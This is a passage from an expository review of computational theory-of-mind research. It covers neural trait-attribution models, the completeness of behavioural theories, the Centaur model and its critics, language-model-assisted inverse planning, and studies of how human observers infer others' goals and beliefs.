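ToMnet learned to predict the effects of false beliefs. If an object moved while an actor could not see it, the network predicted that the actor would go back to the old location. But Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train the actors to report where they thought each object was, and then train ToMnet on these reports, to get explicit statements of belief. They doubt that this method will scale, since an observer in the real world has much less access to what others believe.

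In *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used one network to compute a trait vector from three of an actor's past episodes, and another to turn that vector into the weights of the part that makes predictions. Actors with different traits therefore get different prediction weights, even in the same situation. The actors had to find a key and a door in their preferred colour. They differed in this preference, in how far they could see, and in whether they searched at random or by testing guesses about where things were.

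With all types mixed together in training, the new network correctly identified what a guess-testing actor was currently trying to do 82 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for ToMnet. It correctly predicted the actor's next action 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for ToMnet, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. When the types appeared one after another in training, accuracy on intentions fell to about 55 per cent for the new network and about 50 per cent for ToMnet.

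The generated weights formed clusters by colour, search strategy and range of vision. Nguyen and colleagues trained the network on labels for the actors' colour preferences and intentions, so the colour clusters were expected. They gave it no labels for strategy or vision, so those clusters are better evidence that traits can emerge from behaviour alone. But the clusters for the two strategies lay close together when actors could see furthest, because an actor who sees most of the room has little need to search.

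One could instead decide what the parameters mean before fitting them. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) want to answer questions such as how aggressive or flexible a doctor's decisions seem. They consider neural-network planners uninterpretable for this purpose, so they fix some parts of the decision model and estimate a few meaningful parameters in the rest. The results are easier to read, but the designer again has to list the possible faults.

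### How much predictable behaviour a theory captures

A theory of behaviour can predict badly because it is wrong or because the behaviour is hard to predict. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They define a theory's *completeness* as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that it delivers:

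completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

They tested it on people's attempts to imitate coin flips. Online participants typed strings of eight heads and tails, and were told they would be paid only if a computer could not confidently identify the strings as human. After removing people who kept repeating a string, the researchers had 21,975 strings from 471 participants. They then tried to predict the eighth flip in each string from the first seven.

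Always giving heads a probability of 0.5 produces a mean squared error of 0.25. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that recorded how often heads followed each of the 128 possible openings. People alternated too much. For example, they chose heads 60 per cent of the time after tails, heads, tails.

One existing explanation is that people imagine drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the urn holds five heads and five tails, drawing a head lowers the chance of another to four in nine. In another theory, each flip depends on all the earlier ones, with recent flips counting more.

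| Prediction rule | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0% |
| Urn theory | 0.2494 | 10% |
| Theory with fading influence of past flips | 0.2492 | 13% |
| Lookup table | 0.2439 | 100% |

The better theory reduced the error by 0.0008 out of a possible 0.0061, or about 13 per cent. In a second task, distinguishing human strings from real coin flips, it achieved 15 per cent of the possible reduction. Both percentages are approximate, because the uncertainty in the errors is about as large as the theory's whole improvement. A decision tree that combined features researchers already used, such as the number of heads and the length of runs, achieved 93 per cent of the possible reduction on the first task. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that researchers roughly knew which features mattered but had not combined them well.

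A theory can also be nearly complete despite a large error. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) examined how 179 students valued 50 lotteries. Prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, had an error of 67.4, compared with 103.8 for the naive rule and 65.6 for a lookup table. It was therefore 95 per cent complete. Most of its remaining error came from differences between people and other variation that the lotteries alone could not predict.

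Completeness depends on the data and on the features available for prediction, and it doesn't show whether a theory identifies the right cause. A lookup table is 100 per cent complete by definition, but it doesn't explain why people behave as they do. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that prospect theory may have scored well because it matches how people think or because it is flexible enough to match the table's predictions. In the café example, a preference for the far café and a false belief about the near one predict the same walks, so they would have the same completeness.

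### Centaur and its critics

A lookup table works only when the same situations recur many times. For richer behaviour, a large neural network can give a rough idea of how much is predictable. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious example, Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset describes 160 psychological experiments in plain English and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

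Binz and colleagues held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave these people's actual choices a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for specialised cognitive models and 0.56 for Llama without the extra training (figures converted from the published log losses). It outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. It also did better on a familiar task with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships. In simulations of that kind of task, some of Centaur's simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated what had paid off and some did both, a mix also found in real groups of people.

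Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what follows from this. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence that a model shares their mental mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts the value of the Psych-101 data, but its main objection is that Centaur lacks a theory. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

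Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. On the four tasks where Centaur had done best, they deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J, or removed everything except the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four when given only the choices.

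Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. Centaur also makes some use of the text, since it predicted better with the original input in every comparison. Repeating and alternating are real human habits, and a specialised model of how people learn from rewards may fit poorly because it leaves them out. But a network that predicts someone's next key press from such a habit may reveal nothing about how much the person values the reward.

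### Turning a network's predictions into a readable rule

A network that predicts well can still help researchers find an explanation by revealing where their current one fails. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. A language model generated a verbal rule that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only when there is a tie.

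Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. Neither model can predict pure noise, so these choices likely contained a pattern that the rule had missed. In many of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics (simple rules that ignore some of the available information). The new model predicted choices as well as Centaur, and people could understand how it worked.

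The model's weights still need interpreting. When a reliable expert favours one product and several other experts favour its rival, someone who always weighs reliability against the number of ratings may choose the reliable expert's favourite 30 per cent of the time. Someone who switches at random between counting ratings and following the reliable expert may do the same. Varying the number of ratings could distinguish them. As more of the other experts favour the rival, the person who weighs both should side with the reliable expert less often, while the person who switches should do so just as often as before.

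## Language models as the source of hypotheses and priors

The designer of a network trained directly on people's behaviour has to work out what the network has learned. A more recent design keeps the readable structure of inverse planning and uses a language model to write its parts. In the café example, the language model can suggest that the friend believed the near café was closed, a possibility that a person previously had to think of. It can also supply a prior or estimate how likely the walk is under each hypothesis. A conventional program then applies Bayes' rule. The designer no longer has to build a new model by hand for each situation, but the answer depends on the hypotheses and probabilities the language model supplies.

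### From a description to a posterior

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) present a system called LIRAS in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. One of its inputs is a version of the gem puzzle, which consists of written rules, a series of images of the maze, and a question about which of four gems the player wants. In one example, the player walks a few steps up and then turns right.

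The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first translates the rules into a planning program. The program lists the kinds of object in the maze and the available actions, with each action's conditions and effects. For instance, unlocking a door requires a key of the right colour. If the code is invalid, LIRAS has the model write it again.

The language model then describes the player by listing the possible goals, what the player can see, the penalty for each action and how reliably the player chooses well. It also goes through the images one square at a time, recording what each contains. A program works out the player's moves from these records.

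The rest is ordinary inverse planning with a softmax actor. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination of goal, belief, reward and cost that the description allows.

Suppose each step reduces the player's utility by 1, β is 1, and the player can only go left or right. A wrong turn adds two steps, one there and one back, so the player chooses the correct direction with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If each key opens only one door, a player who wanted gem A, C or D would go left, where the nearest blue keys are. If keys are reusable, the single key on the right is enough to reach gem A.

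| | Gem A | Gem B | Gem C | Gem D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two steps right, keys work once | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two steps right, keys are reusable | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

People and LIRAS both showed this pattern: they rated gem B more likely under the first rule, and A and B about equally likely under the second. GPT-4o, which answered directly from the rules and images, gave B a probability of 80 per cent and A only 5 per cent even when keys were reusable.

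### How LIRAS compared with people

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on three kinds of task. In one, a student looks for a food truck, as in Baker and colleagues' example. In another, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and can pick up packages on the way. The third kind was a gem puzzle, for which 100 people rated the possible goals. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with people's average answers. In the third column, Gemini wrote the same planning program and description as in LIRAS but answered the question without the Bayesian calculation.

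| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | LIRAS without Bayesian step | OpenAI o3 | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gems: standard rules | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
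| Gems: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

LIRAS averaged 0.77 over the nine rows, and o3 averaged 0.63. On the gem puzzles, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The scores date from June 2025, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

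The Bayesian step clearly mattered for Gemini, which averaged only 0.24 without it. Ying and colleagues did not ask o3 to do the inference using the finished planning program, so the experiment does not show whether a stronger model would also need the separate Bayesian step.

The tasks also made the language model's job fairly easy, because the instructions stated the rules, the possible actions and the size of the grid. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people can often work out such rules from common sense when nobody states them.

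Even with equal priors, the language model influences the result because it generates the possibilities to be considered. The instructions to the model include an example with light and dark ground, in which the cost of a step on dark ground is 4, 2 or 1. If these were the only options, the inferred cost could never exceed 4, however far someone walked to avoid the dark ground.

The list also covers only part of what might explain an action. The language model can write new goals, beliefs and costs, but Ying and colleagues fixed the planner, which pursues its goals efficiently apart from random error. If LIRAS were used to explain why Alice turned into the donut shop, it could attribute this to her tastes, a false belief or noise, but not to hyperbolic discounting.

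### Leaving more of the model to the language model

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model mainly for the likelihoods. The system answers questions about a person searching for things in an apartment. Each question supplies the hypotheses, for example that the person wants one object or another, and the language model estimates how probable each action is under each hypothesis.

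Large language models know more about the world, but small ones are cheaper to train for a particular task. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small model on simulated household behaviour and use it to adjust a large one:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

Suppose the large model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the person opening the fridge and 0.5 to the person opening the cupboard. Training has raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 0.3 to 0.6. The adjusted probability for the fridge is then 0.78.

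With models of up to 405 billion parameters, the system answered 81.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for people. However, the training examples and the test both came from household simulations, so the result shows only that the likelihoods suit simulated people. Real people may search less systematically.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* leaves even more to the language model, which writes the hypotheses, estimates the likelihoods and can also supply the prior. In one test, someone walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, sees that it is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, each with the same prior probability. The system gave a probability of 48 per cent to the hypothesis that the person liked Japanese food best, then Chinese,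 then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the same 20 hypotheses directly, it gave this one 1 per cent.

A further test measured how well the systems' answers correlated with an exact Bayesian calculation. With GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.94 when a program computed the posterior and 0.97 when GPT-4o computed it from the same kind of likelihoods. With the older GPT-3.5, it was 0.62 with the program and about zero without it. GPT-4o could therefore do the arithmetic, but it needed to consider each hypothesis separately, since the correlation was 0.26 when it was just asked to think step by step about all of them.

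| System | Hypotheses | Prior | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Language model | Equal | Softmax planner |
| Zhang and colleagues | Given in the question | Equal in effect | Language model |
| *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* | Language model | Equal or from the language model | Language model |

The last test in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind* shows how a generated list of hypotheses can limit the answer. An observer has to book a restaurant for a colleague's birthday after watching her choose four meals. She eats something plain when she is ill or in a small town with few options, and Thai food once when she has a real choice. The system gave Thai and Indian food, both of which she likes, a combined probability of 0.37, compared with 0.05 when the language model answered directly. But each hypothesis about particular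 cuisines named only one, so the list had no hypothesis that she loves both. It did include the hypothesis that her family is from Greece, which nothing in the story suggested. The paper warns that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the inference could then reinforce.

### When the right hypothesis never comes up

In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) studied a task whose main difficulty is finding the right hypothesis. In an earlier experiment, 218 people had each played 300 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against one of seven computer opponents. Each computer followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time. The simplest rules depended only on one previous move, such as playing what would beat the computer's own last move. Others also depended on who had won the last round.

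People won between 58 and 67 per cent of rounds against the four simple opponents, where chance is 33 per cent. They won about 40 per cent against two opponents whose moves depended on the last result, and did no better than chance against the most complex one.

Cross and colleagues had GPT-4o play the same opponents. After each round, it generated a strategy in words that might explain the opponent's moves. The system then scored its best strategies by how well they predicted the next moves, giving more weight to recent rounds. This procedure only approximates Bayes' rule, and the prior is implicit in which strategies the language model tends to generate.

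The system won 74 to 77 per cent of rounds against three of the simple opponents, and had the same difficulty as people with the complex ones. The exception was an opponent that copied the player's last move. People noticed this easily, but GPT-4o often inferred that the opponent was playing whatever would beat the system's last move. After playing rock, the system would therefore predict paper, play scissors and lose to the opponent's rock. The system did well against this opponent when Llama 3 replaced GPT-4o.

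Cross and colleagues then gave the system a description of the opponent's rule, and it won more than 80 per cent of rounds against every opponent except the most complex. The system did almost as well when it chose from a list of all seven rules, so for most opponents the difficulty was in coming up with the rule.

Neither keeping more proposals under consideration nor making them more random helped. If a language model hardly ever suggests the right kind of rule, more suggestions mostly means more wrong ones. A hint to watch how the opponent's moves changed after a win, loss or tie raised the win rates against the two result-dependent opponents to 67 and 72 per cent. A designer may therefore get more from telling the language model what kinds of trait to consider than from asking it for a longer list.

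### How rational language models expect people to be

A complete list of hypotheses is not enough if the likelihoods are wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five language models from 2024 could predict what a person would choose between gambles. The test used 9,831 problems from a large dataset, each answered by at least 15 people.

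They compared the predictions with people's choices and with a simple rational rule, which always picks the gamble with the higher *expected value* (the average payoff, weighted by probability). For example, a 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so the rule picks it over a certain $5. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| | With expected value | With people's choices |
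|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

The best models predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the higher expected value, but people often don't. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

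Part of the mismatch could arise because each model gave one definite choice where people were often divided. But Liu and colleagues also asked the models for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and the correlation with expected value was only slightly lower. Answering without step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.28, but its correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48.

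An observer that used such predictions as likelihoods would misread ordinary caution. Suppose someone takes the certain $5, and the observer considers it equally likely beforehand that the person was trying to do well or chose at random. If the language model's predicted probability that someone trying to do well would take the $5 is only 5 per cent, the probability of random choice rises to 0.91. If 60 per cent of people who are trying to do well take the $5, the correct figure is 0.45.

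Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others together, for example, suggests a stronger preference than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Both rankings were close to that of a Bayesian model that assumes softmax choice, with correlations of 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for people. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o and people was 0.87.

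The language models' outputs therefore resembled people's inferences about others more than people's actual choices. This makes agreement with human observers a weak test of whether an inference is correct. Ying and colleagues evaluated LIRAS by such agreement, and LIRAS also assumes that actors are roughly rational. If human observers share that assumption, LIRAS can match their inferences closely even when both are wrong about the actor.

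Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so they could not directly compare people with language models on that task. They suggest that language models may learn an inaccurate picture of people from their training text, because editing removes many errors of reasoning.

### Newer models

Studies of more recent models have mostly examined the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of what they expect from people. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models' choices were similar to their expectations of people, and GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99 per cent of gambles with a higher expected value than the safe option and 3 per cent of those with a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 84 and 11 per cent. When the expected values were equal,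 GPT-5.2 accepted only 28 per cent of gambles, so it somewhat preferred the safe option.

Models can be much less rational in other tasks. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models that had to learn payoffs from experience acted as if they gave too little weight to rare events, and in most cases strayed further from the best choice than people did. Bini and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. The largest models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are older than GPT-5.2.

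Even when a language model makes human-like choices, the cause can be different. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium product. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model more likely to choose the premium one, as it does with people. According to the theory they tested, this happens in people because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models for which this could be measured, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A language model could therefore correctly predict that someone will buy the premium product as a treat, but be wrong about how they would respond to a price rise.

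Some recent work has language models simulate the whole process. In *Mental World Modeling*, Fei and Zhao (2026) represent what is physically happening and what each person believes, wants and feels, then simulate how each possible action would change both. For example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away, and the system has to predict that she will search the old place. All eight language models they tested predicted people's decisions in such stories less accurately without the mental states. Most of the remaining gap to human performance came from errors in simulating what would happen next. Their system scores possible actions but does not compute a posterior over lasting traits. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related framework with separate terms for cognitive bias and for the influence of earlier mental states, so it can at least represent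 some departures from rationality.

Accurate prediction is a poor guide to how well a language model infers traits. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests models on simulated worlds with many actors. GLM-5.3 was the best model in the benchmark's main group at forecasting quantities in these worlds, but it scored below chance at identifying the actors' traits.

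## Do human observers reason as the models do?

Researchers have judged many Bayesian theory-of-mind models by how closely their inferences match people's. A close match could mean that people perform a similar calculation, or that they reach similar answers by a shortcut that takes less computation. The difference matters most when an actor is mistaken or has an unusual plan, because a shortcut that works on ordinary behaviour may fail in those cases.

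### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues reported some of the first detailed tests in 2009. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze towards one of three goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was.

Baker and colleagues tested how well three inverse-planning models and a heuristic predicted the ratings. The three models were all built on softmax choice and a preference for short paths, and differed only in their prior over goals. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, its goal has a probability γ of changing after each step. In the third, the goal is fixed but the alien may want to visit another place on the way. The heuristic uses only the latest move, and the inferred goal is whatever the alien has just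 moved towards. Baker and colleagues wrote it as an extreme case of the second model, with γ = 1, so that earlier moves carry no information about the present goal.

Suppose an alien has two possible goals, A and B. The path so far gives A a probability of 0.9, and the next step is eight times as probable if the alien wants B. If the goal is fixed, the probability of A falls to 0.53. If the alien had a 0.25 chance of picking a new goal at random before that step, the probability of A falls to 0.33. The heuristic, which leaves out the earlier path, gives 0.11.

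The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average answers in three tasks. Baker and colleagues fitted the parameters on some of the animations and tested them on the rest.

| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the alien going now? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Where was it going at an earlier point? | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
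| Which route will it take next time? | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the second task, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged the alien's goal at a marked point along it. Models with a fixed goal must give the same answer for every point on a path, but people's answers changed along the way. In the third task, 23 people saw an alien reach the same goal several times and predicted its route from a new starting place. When it had made a detour through the same spot from several directions, they expected it to do so again. In a model with changing goals, such a detour is a temporary change of goal, which gives no reason to expect another.

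The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first task, because on most paths the latest move reveals the goal. The two differed mainly in mazes where the wall had a gap and the alien had gone round the wall instead. At one pause, the alien's latest move fitted goals A and B equally well, and the heuristic rated them about equally. People rated A nearly twice as likely, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. This is good evidence that people considered the whole path, although the animations made that easier by leaving a trail on the screen.

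The results are weaker evidence about which prior people bring to such tasks, because no single model did well on all three. Even within the changing-goals model, the best value of γ was 0.25 in the first task and 0.65 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggested that people infer from the behaviour itself which kind of goal to expect, and proposed a hierarchical model to represent this. Without such a model, a researcher has to look at people's answers to find out which prior to use.

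### Food trucks and hidden carts

The aliens knew the layout of their mazes, so observers did not have to consider false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model that infers beliefs and desires together. Sixteen people watched a student look for lunch in 73 versions of the food-truck scene, in which one parking spot is hidden behind a building. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot.

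In a second experiment, 176 people had to infer the positions of three food carts that only the actor could see. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that either of the first two carts might be closed. In one scene, he looks north, goes to look west, then returns to the north cart and eats there. People concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan one was in the west and must have been closed. If the north cart had been Afghan and open, he would have stopped there at once. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have gone on to look for the Afghan one in the east.

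The full model was tested against three alternatives. One assumed that the actor always knows the truth, and another that walking takes no effort. The third used learned weights to link the actor's movements directly to people's ratings, without modelling mental states.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
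| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The effort of walking matters because a long walk round a building is evidence of hope only if the walker would prefer a shorter one. The movement cues predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did but predicted the other two measures less well, even though the researchers had fitted ten weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second.

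The correlation of 0.91 for desires rests on less evidence than 73 scenes might suggest, because the scenes fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the hidden spot and coming back. People's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, and the small differences had almost no correlation with the model's predictions (0.07). The within-type correlation for beliefs was 0.28. The model therefore captured how people distinguish the types of scene, but it captured differences within a type only for beliefs.

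Baker and colleagues also excluded five scenes from the analysis because the student's path did not fit the assumption of a rational actor. The experiment therefore does not show what people infer from irrational behaviour, where models of biased actors would differ most from this one.

### Matching people and finding the truth

Like Alice and Beth, the student in the animations had no real tastes, so the ratings could not show whether an inference was correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers who expect efficient walking will usually be right, because walking to food is an ancient activity that people probably plan well. But they add that people may also expect good planning in settings where others do not plan well, such as choices between gambles.

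Checking the accuracy of an observer's inferences requires an actor whose preferences the researcher knows. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, participants watched artificial predators and inferred how much weight each one gave to features of the environment. A Bayesian inverse-reinforcement-learning model explained how they did this. People can therefore infer an actor's real preferences in some settings, although the preferences of a programmed predator that pursues its rewards are easier to infer than those of a person who procrastinates.

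### Observers who ignore beliefs

Inferring someone's beliefs as well as their desires can take a lot of calculation. If a friend might think that each of ten cafés is open or closed, an observer has 1,024 possible sets of beliefs to combine with every possible preference. An observer who assumes that the friend knows which cafés are open has only one set to consider.

Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman (2025), in *Belief Neglect*, investigated when people make the full inference and when they use a shortcut. Participants ignored another agent's beliefs when they could predict its behaviour without them. This appeared to be their default, and they became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required them to infer them. The training result shows that participants had ignored beliefs even though they were capable of the full inference.

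The shortcut is tempting in the café example because an observer can predict where the friend will be at ten o'clock without considering whether the friend holds a false belief. But an observer who ignores that possibility when choosing a birthday present might buy the friend a voucher for the wrong café.

An observer who neglects beliefs resembles the 2017 model in which the actor always knows the truth, which fitted people's desire ratings clearly worse than the full model did. The difference may come from what the experiments asked people to do. Before the food-truck task, Baker and colleagues explained what the student could and could not see. They showed his field of view on the screen throughout and asked about his beliefs in every scene. This could have worked like the training in Nasvytis and colleagues' study. If so, the food-truck results show how people reason when an experimenter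 draws their attention to beliefs, and people may reason more simply when nobody does.

People's statements about an agent's beliefs can also be a poor guide to what they have inferred. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), participants watched an agent collect keys hidden in boxes and ranked statements about what it believed the boxes contained. The best single predictor of a statement's rank was how much the belief had helped cause the agent's actions. Someone may therefore be quite sure that the agent holds a belief but rank it low because it explains little. A researcher who treated such rankings as probabilities would wrongly conclude that people had made errors in inferring the agent's beliefs.

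People can also depart from the rational-actor model in ways that make them more accurate. In *Plans, habits, and theory of mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed in a series of studies that observers respond to the factors that make behaviour more habitual or more planned. Such an observer could consider that the friend may pass the near café out of habit. The finding counts against models that treat every action as planned, but it is compatible with Bayesian inference, because a designer can add habit as a hypothesis.

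### More plans than an observer can consider

Inferring a rational actor's goal is also hard when there are many ways to reach it, because an exact observer has to compare the actor's path with every alternative. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) describes a robot that has to collect three parts to make a key for one of two doors. Its path so far suits the orange door, but there is a shorter path to the orange parts. A full inverse-planning model accounts for the shorter path and infers that the robot is heading for the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people often miss the shorter path and choose orange. Unlike the puzzle solvers with small search budgets, this actor plans well, but the observer lacks the capacity to compare every path.

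For each goal g, the full model adds up the possible plans p that would achieve it:

P(path | g) ∝ sum over p of P(path | p) × P(p | g)

Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative replaces the first factor with P(p | path), the probability that the path brings this plan to mind. A plan comes to mind more easily if little of it remains to be done. At the bias strength they chose, a plan with four fewer steps left gets about seven times as much weight, before rescaling. The observer therefore favours goals that look nearly complete and pays less attention to whether the actor has been efficient so far.

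Forty-seven adults in Japan watched an agent gather coloured shapes and judged which of four products it was making. The full model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.765, and the alternative's was 0.916. Across the nine scenes, the full model fitted their ratings less well when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, and so more possible paths (correlation −0.714). The alternative showed no significant trend.

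The two models would disagree less often in everyday life than these figures suggest, because Nakahashi and Yamada arranged the shapes so that the models would favour different products. Nine scenes are also few for a claim about complexity. The full model described some participants better than the alternative did. The average correlation with an individual's ratings was 0.513 for the full model and 0.738 for the alternative, in which the researchers fitted the strength of the bias to each person. This fitting helped raise the second figure, but the variation between participants suggests that an average over observers can hide differences in how people reason.

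### Guessing first and checking afterwards

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes an observer who does not consider every goal but still uses Bayes' rule. In its version of the block puzzle, the actor may be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allow, which leaves between 145 and 807 possibilities in each scene. The observer repeats four steps after every move:

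1. It proposes N new words, mostly by completing the letters that the actor has just stacked. A simple model of which letters tend to follow one another supplies the completions.
2. It gives each new word a weight, which is the word's prior probability times the probability of all the moves so far if that were the goal, divided by the probability of proposing that word.
3. It multiplies the weights of its earlier guesses by the probability of the latest move.
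4. It keeps N guesses, drawn at random according to their weights, and merges any duplicates.

The division in the second step stops a word from seeming likely just because it comes to mind easily. Suppose "pink" and "think" have equal priors, but the first step proposes "pink" six times as often. The actor then puts the t on top of the p, which makes little sense for someone spelling "pink" but could free an h for "think". If the moves are 20 times as probable under "think", each proposal of "think" gets 120 (20 × 6) times the weight of a proposal of "pink". Since "pink" is proposed six times as often, the totals favour "think" by 20 to 1 on average, as Bayes' rule requires.

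This procedure gives the same answer as an exact calculation if the observer makes very many guesses, but an observer who makes only a few may never think of the right word. If each guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, an observer who makes two guesses after each of five moves will miss the word 35 per cent of the time.

One hundred people typed guesses at several points in each of eight scenes. The researchers compared these guesses with the models' by dividing the overlap between the two distributions by their combined area. This score is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no words in common.

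| Comparison with people's average guesses | Score | Approximate share of probability on the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing and checking, N = 2 | 0.35 | 52% |
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 0.31 | 47% |
| Guessing without checking (best version) | 0.32 | 48% |
| One half of the participants against the other | 0.44 | 61% |

The combined model matched people best, but its lead over the rival models was smaller than the gap between its fit and people's agreement with one another. Individual types of scene provide clearer evidence. In scenes where the actor's moves made an obvious guess irrational, people were considerably more accurate than the model that guessed without checking, so they must have been using the moves to reject words. When the first few moves suggested a misleading word, people kept it as a candidate after it had stopped making sense, as the two-guess version did and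 the exact calculation did not. People's answers also varied about as much as the two-guess version's, whereas an exact observer would give the same answer every time.

The prior mattered here as well. A prior based on word frequencies in ordinary text fit substantially worse, so the researchers had to flatten the frequencies to make rare words more probable. People apparently expect more unusual words in a word game than in conversation, a sensible expectation that a model trained only on text would lack.

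### Tracking what someone knows

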